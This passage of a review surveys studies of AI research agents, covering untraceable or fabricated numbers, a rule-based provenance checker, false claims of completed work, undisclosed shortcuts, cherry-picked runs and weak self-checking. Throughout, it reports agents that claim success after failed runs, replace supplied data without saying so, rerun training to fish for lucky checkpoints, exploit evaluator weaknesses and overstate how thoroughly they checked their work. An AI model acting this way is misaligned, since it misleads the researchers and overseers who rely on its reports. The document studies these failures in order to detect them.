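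The labels also leave out some false statements. Alfaqeeh and colleagues extracted only numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, because whole numbers are mostly counts and years. The sample would therefore exclude a false claim of using ten seeds, or a sentence about an experiment that never took place. Lee and colleagues' judge found false claims of completed work in 68 submissions, and some of these are closer to what people usually mean by fabrication than a misplaced decimal is.

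The labels also wouldn't reveal made-up data of the kind found in MLR-Bench. If an agent generates placeholder data and its code saves the results to a file, a number copied correctly from that file counts as traceable. The two benchmarks therefore don't contradict each other. Fabrication may have become rarer since 2025, because the models are newer and Into the Unknown supplies working code, data and better hardware. However, the two studies' methods differ too much for a direct comparison of their rates to show this.

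### How the provenance checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' tracing program tests whether a number belongs to the right result, which a simple search does not do. The program follows fixed rules and does not use a language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

The program first extracts each number from the paper, along with the words around it. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column heading and caption. It then collects every number from the files the agent's code wrote, such as logs and tables of results. It ignores the paper, the code and any notes, since a number there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

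For each number in the paper, the program finds all the entries that round to the same value. It discards matches from large blocks of raw data and compares the words around the number with the labels of each remaining entry:

score = shared words ÷ (√all distinct words × √words around the number)

If 8 words surround the number, the entry's label has 4 words, and 3 words appear in both, there are 9 distinct words. The score is 3 ÷ (√9 × √8), or about 0.35. Dividing by the square root of the number of distinct words penalises long, general labels, which would otherwise match almost everything.

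A wrong number could still get a high score if the files contain many similar results with similar labels. The program therefore replaces the number in the sentence with each of ten nearby values, called decoys, and scores them the same way. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies a number only if it scores at least 0.12 and higher than all ten decoys.

One paper, for example, reported that a measure of entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The program found the value 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which gave a score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The annotators agreed in both cases.

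The program certified 85 of the 211 results that the annotators had labelled, and 78 of the 85 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval: 84% to 97%). It certified 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the simple search accepted 50. Most of this improvement comes from the word comparison. The decoys mainly protect against chance matches. With them, the program certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong values, down from 18.9%.

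The program's high precision comes with low coverage. After weighting, it certified only 23% of all the results in the held-out sample, and it found about a third of the traceable ones. It missed some traceable results because the sentence contained so many numbers that the right label matched only a small part of it, and others because a log line with a vague label scored higher than the correct entry.

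A language model accepts more of the traceable numbers but also more of the unsupported ones. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers and 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all 19 of which were misattributed. In the subset that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used to compare methods, the program and the model both accepted 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable.

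Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 of the 135 submissions, which contained 14,577 numbers. The program certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 got 14%, although it had met 90% of its integrity conditions. One possible reason for the gap is that the judge checked only a few prominent results, since only two or three conditions per submission were about tracing numbers.

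Part of the gap between agents may come from how clearly they labelled their files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue against this because, in the labelled sample, the program found about half of the traceable numbers for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the other agents. However, they chose the sample so that about 40% of the numbers from each paper were already certified, which tends to make these rates similar. The program also certified 63% of all Sol's numbers, which it could hardly have done if it had found only half of the traceable ones.

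### Shortcuts in reproductions of known methods

A paper can also report its numbers correctly but describe a different experiment from the one that was run. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in reproductions of 30 well-known machine learning methods. For each method, a written contract listed the required datasets, comparison methods and measurements. Their system guided the agent through the work and then checked the numbers, the reasoning and the structure of the code.

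Yu and colleagues report that 93% of the runs executed robustly, but their checks found problems in 17 of the 30, or 57%. One run could have several:

- 16 runs left out part of the evaluation, such as a required dataset.
- 6 changed the experimental procedure without permission.
- 5 lost or replaced an essential part of the method or comparison.
- 4 reached a conclusion that reversed or weakened the original paper's claim.
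- 2 saved results under the wrong file name or label.

The clearest case of false reporting came from a test of PPO, a trial-and-error training method. The agent had to test it on simulated robots whose movements vary continuously, but all nine runs crashed. The agent still reported success at continuous control, based only on results from CartPole, a simple game in which the only moves are pushing a cart left or right.

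In another run, the agent could not download the pretrained version of PEGASUS, a model that summarises text. It trained the model from scratch on 50,000 examples instead, and PEGASUS then did worse than the older models it was meant to beat. Someone unaware of the change could have concluded that the original claim was wrong.

The 57% figure overstates how often agents took hidden shortcuts. Only 11 of the 30 runs changed the procedure or lost an essential part of the method or comparison. In four of the others, the only problem was missing measurements, and Yu and colleagues do not describe what the agent's report claimed about them. One of the 11 is also doubtful, because training was unstable and the expected improvement did not appear, which could be an honest failure to reproduce a result.

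Hardware limits explain many of the problems. Yu and colleagues' sample contract allows a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory and at most 18 hours of computing. Some of the original methods require training on datasets too large for such a machine. An agent in this position has to cut something, and what matters is whether its report discloses the cut. Better hardware alone does not solve the problem. Six of the tasks in Into the Unknown came with eight data-centre chips, and most submissions still failed on integrity.

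The rate also comes from runs under Yu and colleagues' own system, which they designed to prevent shortcuts. An agent without these controls might take more shortcuts.

### Claims that the work is finished

A Chinese-language news report, 科技行者's *AI科学家会撒谎吗* ("Do AI scientists lie?", 2026), describes a test of twelve models on 97 research tasks. The original paper, *FrontierChallenge* (2026), covers six areas, including quantum chemistry, materials and the life sciences. In each task, an agent starts from raw data and has to deliver a consistent set of outputs, such as code, tables, figures and a written report.

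An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. The two best combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex and Grok 4.6 with Claude Code, each passed 20 of the 97 tasks, or 20.6%. The worst passed 3.1%. Average scores, which give credit for partly finished work, ranged from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100. In electrochemistry and environmental science, the best average was 94.9, but no combination passed any task.

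The developers of one of the tested models built *FrontierChallenge*. The benchmark does not seem to favour that model, since the model's pass rate is only 12.4%, according to its technical report, *Apodex 1.1* (2026). Each combination attempted each task once, so small differences between combinations may be due to chance.

The study also compared the agents' final messages with their scores in 970 runs that used Claude Code as the harness. Of the runs that did not pass, 75.5% ended with a message that the work was complete, and only 1.5% with a message that it was still in progress. Some of the completion claims may have been nearly right, because a run that scored 95 may have missed only one requirement. The runs that scored below 50 are stronger evidence, and 科技行者 reports that 61.2% of these also ended with a claim of completion.

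Error messages from the agent's tools were no better at predicting failure, appearing in 80.7% of unsuccessful runs and 94.2% of successful ones.

Someone who reads only the final message therefore learns very little about whether the run succeeded. Successful runs ended with a claim of completion 90.1% of the time, not much more often than unsuccessful ones. At these rates, if a system passes 20.6% of its tasks, a claim of completion raises the probability of a pass to only about 24%.

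## Completed experiments with flawed methods or wrong conclusions

An agent can run its experiments, report them accurately and still draw a conclusion that the results do not support. For example, the dataset may be too easy, or the reported result may come from one lucky run. Checks that compare a paper with its logs, as in *Into the Unknown*, can miss these faults because the paper matches its logs. To find them, evaluators have to examine the experiment's design or give the agent a question with a known answer.

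### Four faults, tested one at a time

Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the version of Sakana's AI Scientist that writes its own code. Agent Laboratory takes a research idea through a literature review, experiments and a report. They looked for four faults: choosing favourable benchmarks (shared datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

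Luo and colleagues invented a task because existing datasets would have confounded the results. A language model may have seen those datasets in training, or may choose one because it is popular. In the invented task, each example is a row of coloured shapes that a hidden rule labels "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to build a classifier that predicts the label.

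To test how AI systems choose benchmarks, the researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and shuffled the list for every run. The system saw each dataset's name and supposed best previous score, and had to pick four. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it picked the first four on the list. A random choice would produce that set about once in 5,000 runs. The share was still 79.6% when the researchers removed the previous scores, so the system was following the list's order, not looking for easy datasets.

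The AI Scientist did respond to the scores. The share of its choices that came from the easiest of five difficulty levels was 18.0% without the scores, close to the 20% expected by chance, and 47.1% with them. These figures come from research plans that the system never carried out, and only about a third of the plans named any of the datasets. They show a bias towards easy tests but not how much that bias would raise the results in a finished paper.

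To test for data leakage, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs.

The high scores came from a different fault: the systems had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had generated. The AI Scientist did this in five runs, reporting 100% in three of them and 97.5% in another. Agent Laboratory did it in two runs, one of which scored 66%, below the 70% limit, so the replacement could not have been detected from the score alone. The papers did not always disclose the change.

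The metrics test used two invented measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours:

weighted accuracy = total weight of correctly labelled rows ÷ total weight of all rows

Luo and colleagues then mislabelled some of the test rows with the most varied shapes, or the most varied colours, so that either the shape measure or the colour measure fell further than the other. A system that chose measures to make its method look better would report only the higher one. Agent Laboratory again followed the order of its instructions. When the shape measure was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure was the lower one. When the colour measure was listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16,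 often using a measure it chose itself. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but a system that ignores the requested measure can still fail to answer the question.

The fourth test, on how test scores influence which experiment is chosen to build on, gave the clearest result. Researchers are supposed to make this choice with separate validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, with training, validation and test scores that all gave the same ranking. They then reversed only the test scores, which should not have changed the choices if the selection was sound.

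| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist, original | AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. After the reversal, the AI Scientist chose the worst candidate about half the time because that candidate now had the best test score. In real projects the scores usually agree much more closely, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the influence of test scores inflates the published results.

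### Detecting the faults with and without logs

Luo and colleagues also tested how well an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which contained it. They inserted faults by hand when the systems' own work rarely or never contained them, as with data leakage. The judge was told which fault to look for and answered yes or no, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

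The table gives false alarms as a share of all fault-free projects.

| Fault | Recall, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Accuracy, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 57.5% | 87% | 42% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 45.5% | 83% | 22% | 80.0% |
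| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 49.0% | 76% | 29% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 53.5% | 67% | 27% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

When given only the paper, the judge did about as well as random guessing. A newer model would probably do better with the logs, but no model can detect a discarded experiment from a paper that doesn't mention it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

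Even with the logs, the judge's fault reports would need checking. About 72% of them were correct in this set, where half of the projects were faulty. If only one project in ten had the fault, about 22% of the reports would be correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate. The hand-inserted faults may also have been easier to find than natural ones.

### The best of many runs

Reporting only a lucky result can make a useless method look good, even if every number is real. Suppose a baseline method has a true accuracy of 60%, and random variation in training gives each run a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An agent makes a change that has no effect and runs the new version five times, getting accuracies of 59.1%, 60.4%, 61.3%, 58.9% and 60.3%. The average is 60.0%, but if the agent reports only the best run, the change appears to add 1.3 points.

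More runs produce a larger apparent gain. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the expected results for a useless change are:

| Number of runs | Expected best accuracy | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0 points |
| 5 | 61.2% | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 61.5% | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 62.5% | 2.5 points |

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the same effect on 2,047 benchmark datasets. It used AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Reporting the best of 10 random seeds raised AUC by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second gain is about 1.6 times the first, as in the invented example. The effect almost disappeared in datasets with 5,000 examples, where scores vary less by chance.

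Two recent agents completed experiments with flawed methods or wrong conclusions in InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI. In its first task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked without internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with those of SDPO, a published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

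GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment. Its method slowed training considerably, and the part that followed the rules achieved 15% at a similar training time. The improvement also seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the best ones. In their transcripts, both recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention its reruns at all. A reader of either write-up could not have worked out how much of the gain was luck.

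Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they had trouble implementing its method and did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO, but did not credit SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. All these results come from a single task, so they don't show how often agents look for runs that score well by chance.

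Selection can also inflate scores inside an automated search, where an agent keeps any change that beats the current best version. If a version scores well by luck and is kept, the agent compares every later change with an inflated score. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, first estimates the standard deviation between runs of the same code. It accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately, but accepts a smaller gain only if a second run with a new seed also beats the current best.

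The two-run rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the current best version's recorded score equals its true average, a useless change has a 50% chance of beating it in one run. The rule lowers the chance of accepting the change to about 26%. An agent that tried ten useless changes would still have about a 95% chance of accepting at least one.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined 16 runs of two methods that repeatedly revise an agent and keep the versions that score best. The methods had scored each version once on each task, and the researchers scored it again eight times. The original scores had risen from round to round, but most of the gains disappeared in the new evaluation.

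Agents can also raise a score by exploiting a weakness in how the evaluator measures it. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research and development tasks, each the best of a model's three attempts. Sixteen solutions (6.3%) exploited such a weakness, and GPT-5.5 produced eight of them. Only three of the 252 (1.2%) used a new approach. The rate of exploitation among all attempts could differ, because picking the best of three favours solutions with inflated scores.

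### Missed and false conclusions

*FIRE-Bench*, by Wang, Bai and colleagues, gives agents questions that researchers have already answered and tests whether the agents reach the right conclusion. Its 30 main tasks come from published studies of how language models behave. An agent gets the question, the datasets and the measures to use, but not the study's design or findings. In one task, the agent must find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. In the original study, accuracy was highest when the information was at the beginning or end.

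A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published result into separate claims and looks for matches between them. Recall is the share of published findings that the agent reached, and precision is the share of the agent's claims that match a published finding. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Each agent did every task three times.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
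|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1% | 48.3% | 46.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 44.8% | 49.0% | 41.9 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 41.7% | 41.4% | 37.9 |
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 36.8% | 36.6% | 31.9 |

Even the agent with the best F1 missed about half of the findings, and about half of its claims matched none of them. Few of the unmatched claims seem to have been discoveries that the original researchers had missed. Of Claude Code's unmatched claims, 65.5% contradicted the published result, 12.7% went beyond the evidence, 10.9% were irrelevant to the question, and only 10.9% were plausible alternatives. For the other agents, between 4.5% and 10.5% of unmatched claims were plausible alternatives.

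The agents made most of their errors when planning the research or drawing conclusions, and fewer when writing or running the code. One task concerned racial bias in medical predictions. The original researchers removed every indication of race from patients' notes, then added a single race label and compared the predictions for different labels. All the agents skipped the removal step, so the notes could still contain other clues to a patient's race, and the agents couldn't isolate the effect of the label. Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 both scored zero on this task.

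The same agent could also reach quite different conclusions across attempts. On the task about long texts, OpenHands with o4-mini averaged an F1 of 57.0 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 40.5. On ten other tasks, from computer vision and neural network analysis, the three agents tested each averaged below 25.

The FIRE-Bench runs date mainly from August 2025, and newer models would probably score higher. The benchmark treats each published finding as correct. Its automatic matching is reasonably reliable, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86 when measured against human judgement.

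### How agents use evidence

An agent can also reach a correct answer by poor reasoning, which checking only the answer would not reveal. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined the steps agents took. The study collected more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120b, each with two harnesses.

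Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others, the agents had to form and test hypotheses, for example to work out which ions a solution contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in the agents' traces (records of their reasoning and actions) by type, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or testing a prediction. It also linked the steps that depended on each other.

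Several patterns were common:

- In 68% of traces, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it.
- In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it.
- In 71%, it never updated a belief.
- In only 26%, it revised a belief because the evidence had refuted it.
- In only 7%, it brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis.

The 68% is the share of traces in which agents ignored evidence, not the share of evidence they ignored. The rate was highest (82%) in tasks with a known procedure, where a result may only confirm that a step worked and ignoring it may do little harm. The 60% rate in hypothesis-driven tasks is more worrying, because agents need the evidence to choose between explanations. Agents also stated untested hypotheses more often in these tasks (63% of traces).

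The study did not compare the agents with human scientists, who also ignore inconvenient results. One of the three tested models assigned the labels based only on what the agents wrote down, so it could have counted evidence as ignored when an agent used it without mentioning it.

The agents were also unreliable in the hypothesis-driven domains. In two of them, identifying ions and working out molecular structures from spectra, the probability that an agent would succeed on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts. If the attempts were independent, an agent with a 55% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row, but it could look fairly capable in a single test.

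### Two questions from unpublished papers

Rediscovery tests need a known answer, but much research has none. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduced shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* An agent works on the main question of a paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, then grade the result as they would a conference submission.

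The researchers took one question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was how to represent and control a chatbot's personality traits. The other was how to detect distribution shift (a change between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives) in models that make predictions from tables. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits. It could search the web, create subagents and send drafts to AI reviewing tools.

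The original authors clearly rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Distribution-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault themselves, including GPU machines that kept crashing. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question on this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Each paper contained interesting minor findings.

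Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft. The papers failed because the agents drew broad conclusions from weak experiments.

The agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up too quickly when the results were poor. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the distribution-shift project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector using the model's internal workings could beat simpler ones. The original author who reviewed the paper pointed out that a few failed attempts cannot prove that.

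The agents did receive useful criticism. The review subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the AI reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But the AI reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. According to one of the original authors, the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

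Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both had time to do so and each used less than half of its budget for model calls. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. The team made five runs, including two pilots whose papers it considered too weak to send to the original authors. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the weak negative result. These problems make the exact scores uncertain,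 but the small datasets and unsupported generalisation are visible in the work itself.

### What a stricter harness could fix

*别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* ("Forget it, AI can't do your research for you yet"; Nature Portfolio, 2026) reports a reply from other researchers, who think that the system had too few guardrails and that a more constrained harness would fix part of the problem. Kapoor's team answered that it was still improving the harness and running more tests.

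The reply is convincing for the broken rules. A program can reject a paper that is too long. The harness barred writing before 48 hours of exploration but let a subagent overrule this, and a stricter harness could remove that option. It is less clear how a fixed rule would make an agent recognise which criticism threatens its main conclusion.

Kirgis and colleagues tested part of this by repeating the distribution-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. An outer loop restarted the agent with a new review whenever it stopped with time and money left. This time, the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a dataset with a real distribution shift, which was an improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. The team had spent less time refining this harness, so a more refined one might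 have produced better results.

The team had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original harness after the pilot runs. Fable 5 made broad changes, some based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems.

Ríos-García and colleagues provide broader evidence that the model matters more than the harness. In their analysis, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, the type and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose harnesses, so a harness designed to enforce good research practice could still have a larger benefit.

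A second experiment gives more direct evidence of how much help an agent would need. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of a successful earlier attempt and let them continue. One or two steps were enough to improve results in tasks with a known procedure, such as training a model to predict a material's properties. When agents had to identify ions, work out molecular structures or plan a chemical synthesis, they improved only after receiving almost the entire solution.

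## How well systems catch their own errors

In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent caught every result that its subagents had misreported, but both final papers still drew unsupported conclusions. A system's perfect record on one kind of error is therefore weak evidence of what share of its errors it catches overall.

### The missing denominator

Recall is easier to measure when a checker reads somebody else's paper, because the evaluator can choose a paper whose errors are already known. A system makes its own errors while it works, so nobody has a list of them. The logs show which ones it caught, and someone else has to audit the work to find the ones it missed:

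recall on own errors = errors caught ÷ (errors caught + further errors found by the audit)

Suppose a system corrects 12 errors while writing a paper. Before an audit, those are the only known errors, so its recall, the share of errors it caught, appears to be 100%. If an audit finds 4 errors the system missed, recall falls to 75%. If a more careful audit finds 12 instead of 4, recall falls to 50%. Audits miss errors too, so the true recall is probably lower than the calculated one.

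The number of errors a system catches can't replace recall, the share of its errors that it catches. A careless system that makes 100 errors and catches 40 catches more than a careful one that makes 10 and catches 9, but its recall is 40%, compared with 90% for the careful system.

The evaluator also has to decide when a mistake counts as an error. Agents constantly write code that crashes and then repair it. Counting these repairs as catches would push recall close to 100% without showing whether the agent finds mistakes that produce no error message.

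Two recent studies count both the errors a system caught and the errors it missed, which are both needed to calculate recall, the share of errors caught. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses command-line tasks that come with an official grader. In *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), two people audited finished papers by hand. Other studies count only the errors caught, or only the runs in which an agent checked its work too leniently, and recall can't be calculated from either count.

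### Self-checks on command-line tasks

A terminal agent works by typing commands into a computer, for example to set up a database. Luo, Wei and colleagues tested ten such agents on the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark, with three runs each. LLM judges located the point in each log where the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded what the agent's own checks found after that. The researchers also replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official grader on the result, which showed whether the solution was wrong before the agent had a chance to fix it.

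| Measure | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks its first complete solution | 99.5% | 98.1% to 100% |
| Check finds a defect, if the solution is wrong (recall) | 61.4% | 48.9% to 71.5% |
| Solution is wrong, if the check reports an error (precision) | 92.7% | 85.5% to 98.7% |
| Agent repairs the solution, if it detected the error | 49.4% | 23.7% to 75.7% |

The agents nearly always checked their work and were usually right when they reported an error, but they missed almost four in ten wrong solutions. Only 51.5% of the solutions that passed an agent's own check were correct. Agents found and fixed about 30% of their wrong first solutions, based on the average detection and repair rates (0.614 × 0.494). Accuracy still rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first solution and the last.

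The 61% recall is measured per wrong solution, not per error. A solution can have several errors, and an agent gets credit for finding any one of them, so its recall per error could be lower.

Research errors may also be harder to notice than a misconfigured database. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in agents' tools. The agents reported the problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an error message, but only 59% of the time when it returned a wrong value that looked plausible. Agents can also misreport how much they checked. In another study the paper cites, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs (about 54% of all runs), they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

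### The log audit in Into the Unknown

Lee and colleagues looked for poor self-checking in research runs that lasted hours or days. They took a random sample of 64 runs from their benchmark and read the logs by hand. Three behaviours were common, and one run could show several:

- Lenient self-checking appeared in 58 runs (91%). The agent treated a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.
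- Insufficient backtracking appeared in 34 runs (53%). The agent noticed an unmet requirement, but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it.
- Unauthorised narrowing of the task appeared in 21 runs (33%). The agent ran fewer experiments, chose an easier comparison or pursued a smaller objective without permission.

According to the paper, the sample came from 105 submissions, although the benchmark has 135. Seven agents with 15 tasks each would make 105, and one passage calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent with submissions that passed the integrity check. The researchers probably drew the sample before they added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, even though the paper describes it as covering all nine agents. If so, the 91% excludes the agent that did best on integrity.

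GPT-5.6 Sol checked its own work leniently in 6 of its 12 runs, while the other models did so in every run. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), narrowed the task in 12 of their 17 runs, compared with 9 of the other 47.

The 91% is the share of runs with at least one lenient check, not the share of errors that agents missed. Some runs have thousands of steps. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 was studying where a model of molecular energies fails. At step 1,922 it declared a table of features complete, and seven steps later it declared the whole paper verified. Its automatic checks confirmed that the document compiled and contained no placeholders. At step 2,466 it discovered that the table listed only 17 of the 27 features.

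In that run, Opus 4.8 found nine substantial errors that its text searches could not have found, by reading the finished pages from start to end. It still missed a requirement to put the complete method before the results. The audit notes do not list every error left in the paper, so even this detailed record cannot show what share of the errors Opus 4.8 caught.

### Checks with the same gaps as the work

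According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the central difficulty is that a checker often relies on the same information as the work it checks. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions, called kernels, at sizes 6 and 7. The program that launched its experiments used a list that included these families only at size 7. Fable 5 then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished.

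The checking program took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of the original plan, and the launcher's list omitted four experiments. The checker found a result for every entry and reported 41 of 41 runs complete with no missing outputs. If the rest of the list matched the plan, the correct figure was 41 of 45. Checking against the plan would have revealed the gap. Fable 5 kept relying on the checker in later reviews, so it never ran the missing experiments.

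Claude Opus 4.8 made a related mistake on a quantum computing task. It had to run its method on four test problems with each of two chip layouts, for eight combinations in total. It skipped some of the runs on the first layout, arguing that their results would match those of runs it already had. Its checker then tested only the four combinations with the second layout, but the agent marked all eight as passed.

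Even a sound check can miss some errors. Earlier in the same run, Opus 4.8 had tested a simulation by confirming that its results converged and that it conserved energy. The agent later noticed that neither check could reveal a wrong constant in the equations, because a simulation of the wrong physical system can also converge and conserve energy. The agent found and corrected the wrong constant.

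In the 34 runs with insufficient backtracking, the agent had already detected that it missed a requirement, so better checks would not have solved the problem. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a new method to predict the energies and forces in materials. The method beat the baseline on one split of the data but did worse than the baseline on the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, Sol noted that it also missed the target for data efficiency and did worse on all three new materials. Sol then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its records were complete.

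### A correct verdict without detection

A system can correctly reject its own paper without identifying the paper's flaws. In the test by Beel and colleagues, the reviewer module of Sakana's AI Scientist rejected all seven of the system's own manuscripts. But it named none of the serious flaws that the researchers had found, and it overlooked missing sections and repeated text. It often criticized the research for using a single small dataset, which was accurate, but the researchers had supplied only that dataset.

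Beel and colleagues also gave the module ten human-written papers, five that conference reviewers had accepted and five they had rejected. The module rejected nine and accepted one that the reviewers had rejected, so it agreed with them on 4 of the 10 papers. These figures imply that it rejected all five of the accepted papers, although the study's text says four.

A program that rejected every paper without reading it would have agreed on 5 of the 10 and rejected all seven of the AI-written manuscripts, so the seven rejections are not evidence that the module detected errors. Scored by its verdicts, the module caught 7 of 7 bad manuscripts, but it identified none of their serious flaws. A newer model would probably find more of the flaws, but an evaluator would have to read its objections to confirm that.

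### Reading the paper and running the code

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a much larger study, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Most of the experiments trained or tested fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

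In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents (32%) publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total. The share of errors caught can't be calculated because the total number of errors is unknown. The other 42 agents may have had nothing to correct, fixed their errors privately, or missed them.

The study has better evidence on how agents check each other. One laboratory founded a journal with agents as referees, which produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about 4 cents each. Referees who saw only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts (69%), but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63%), which disclosed the limitation. The objection was therefore almost useless for telling a hidden weakness from a disclosed one.

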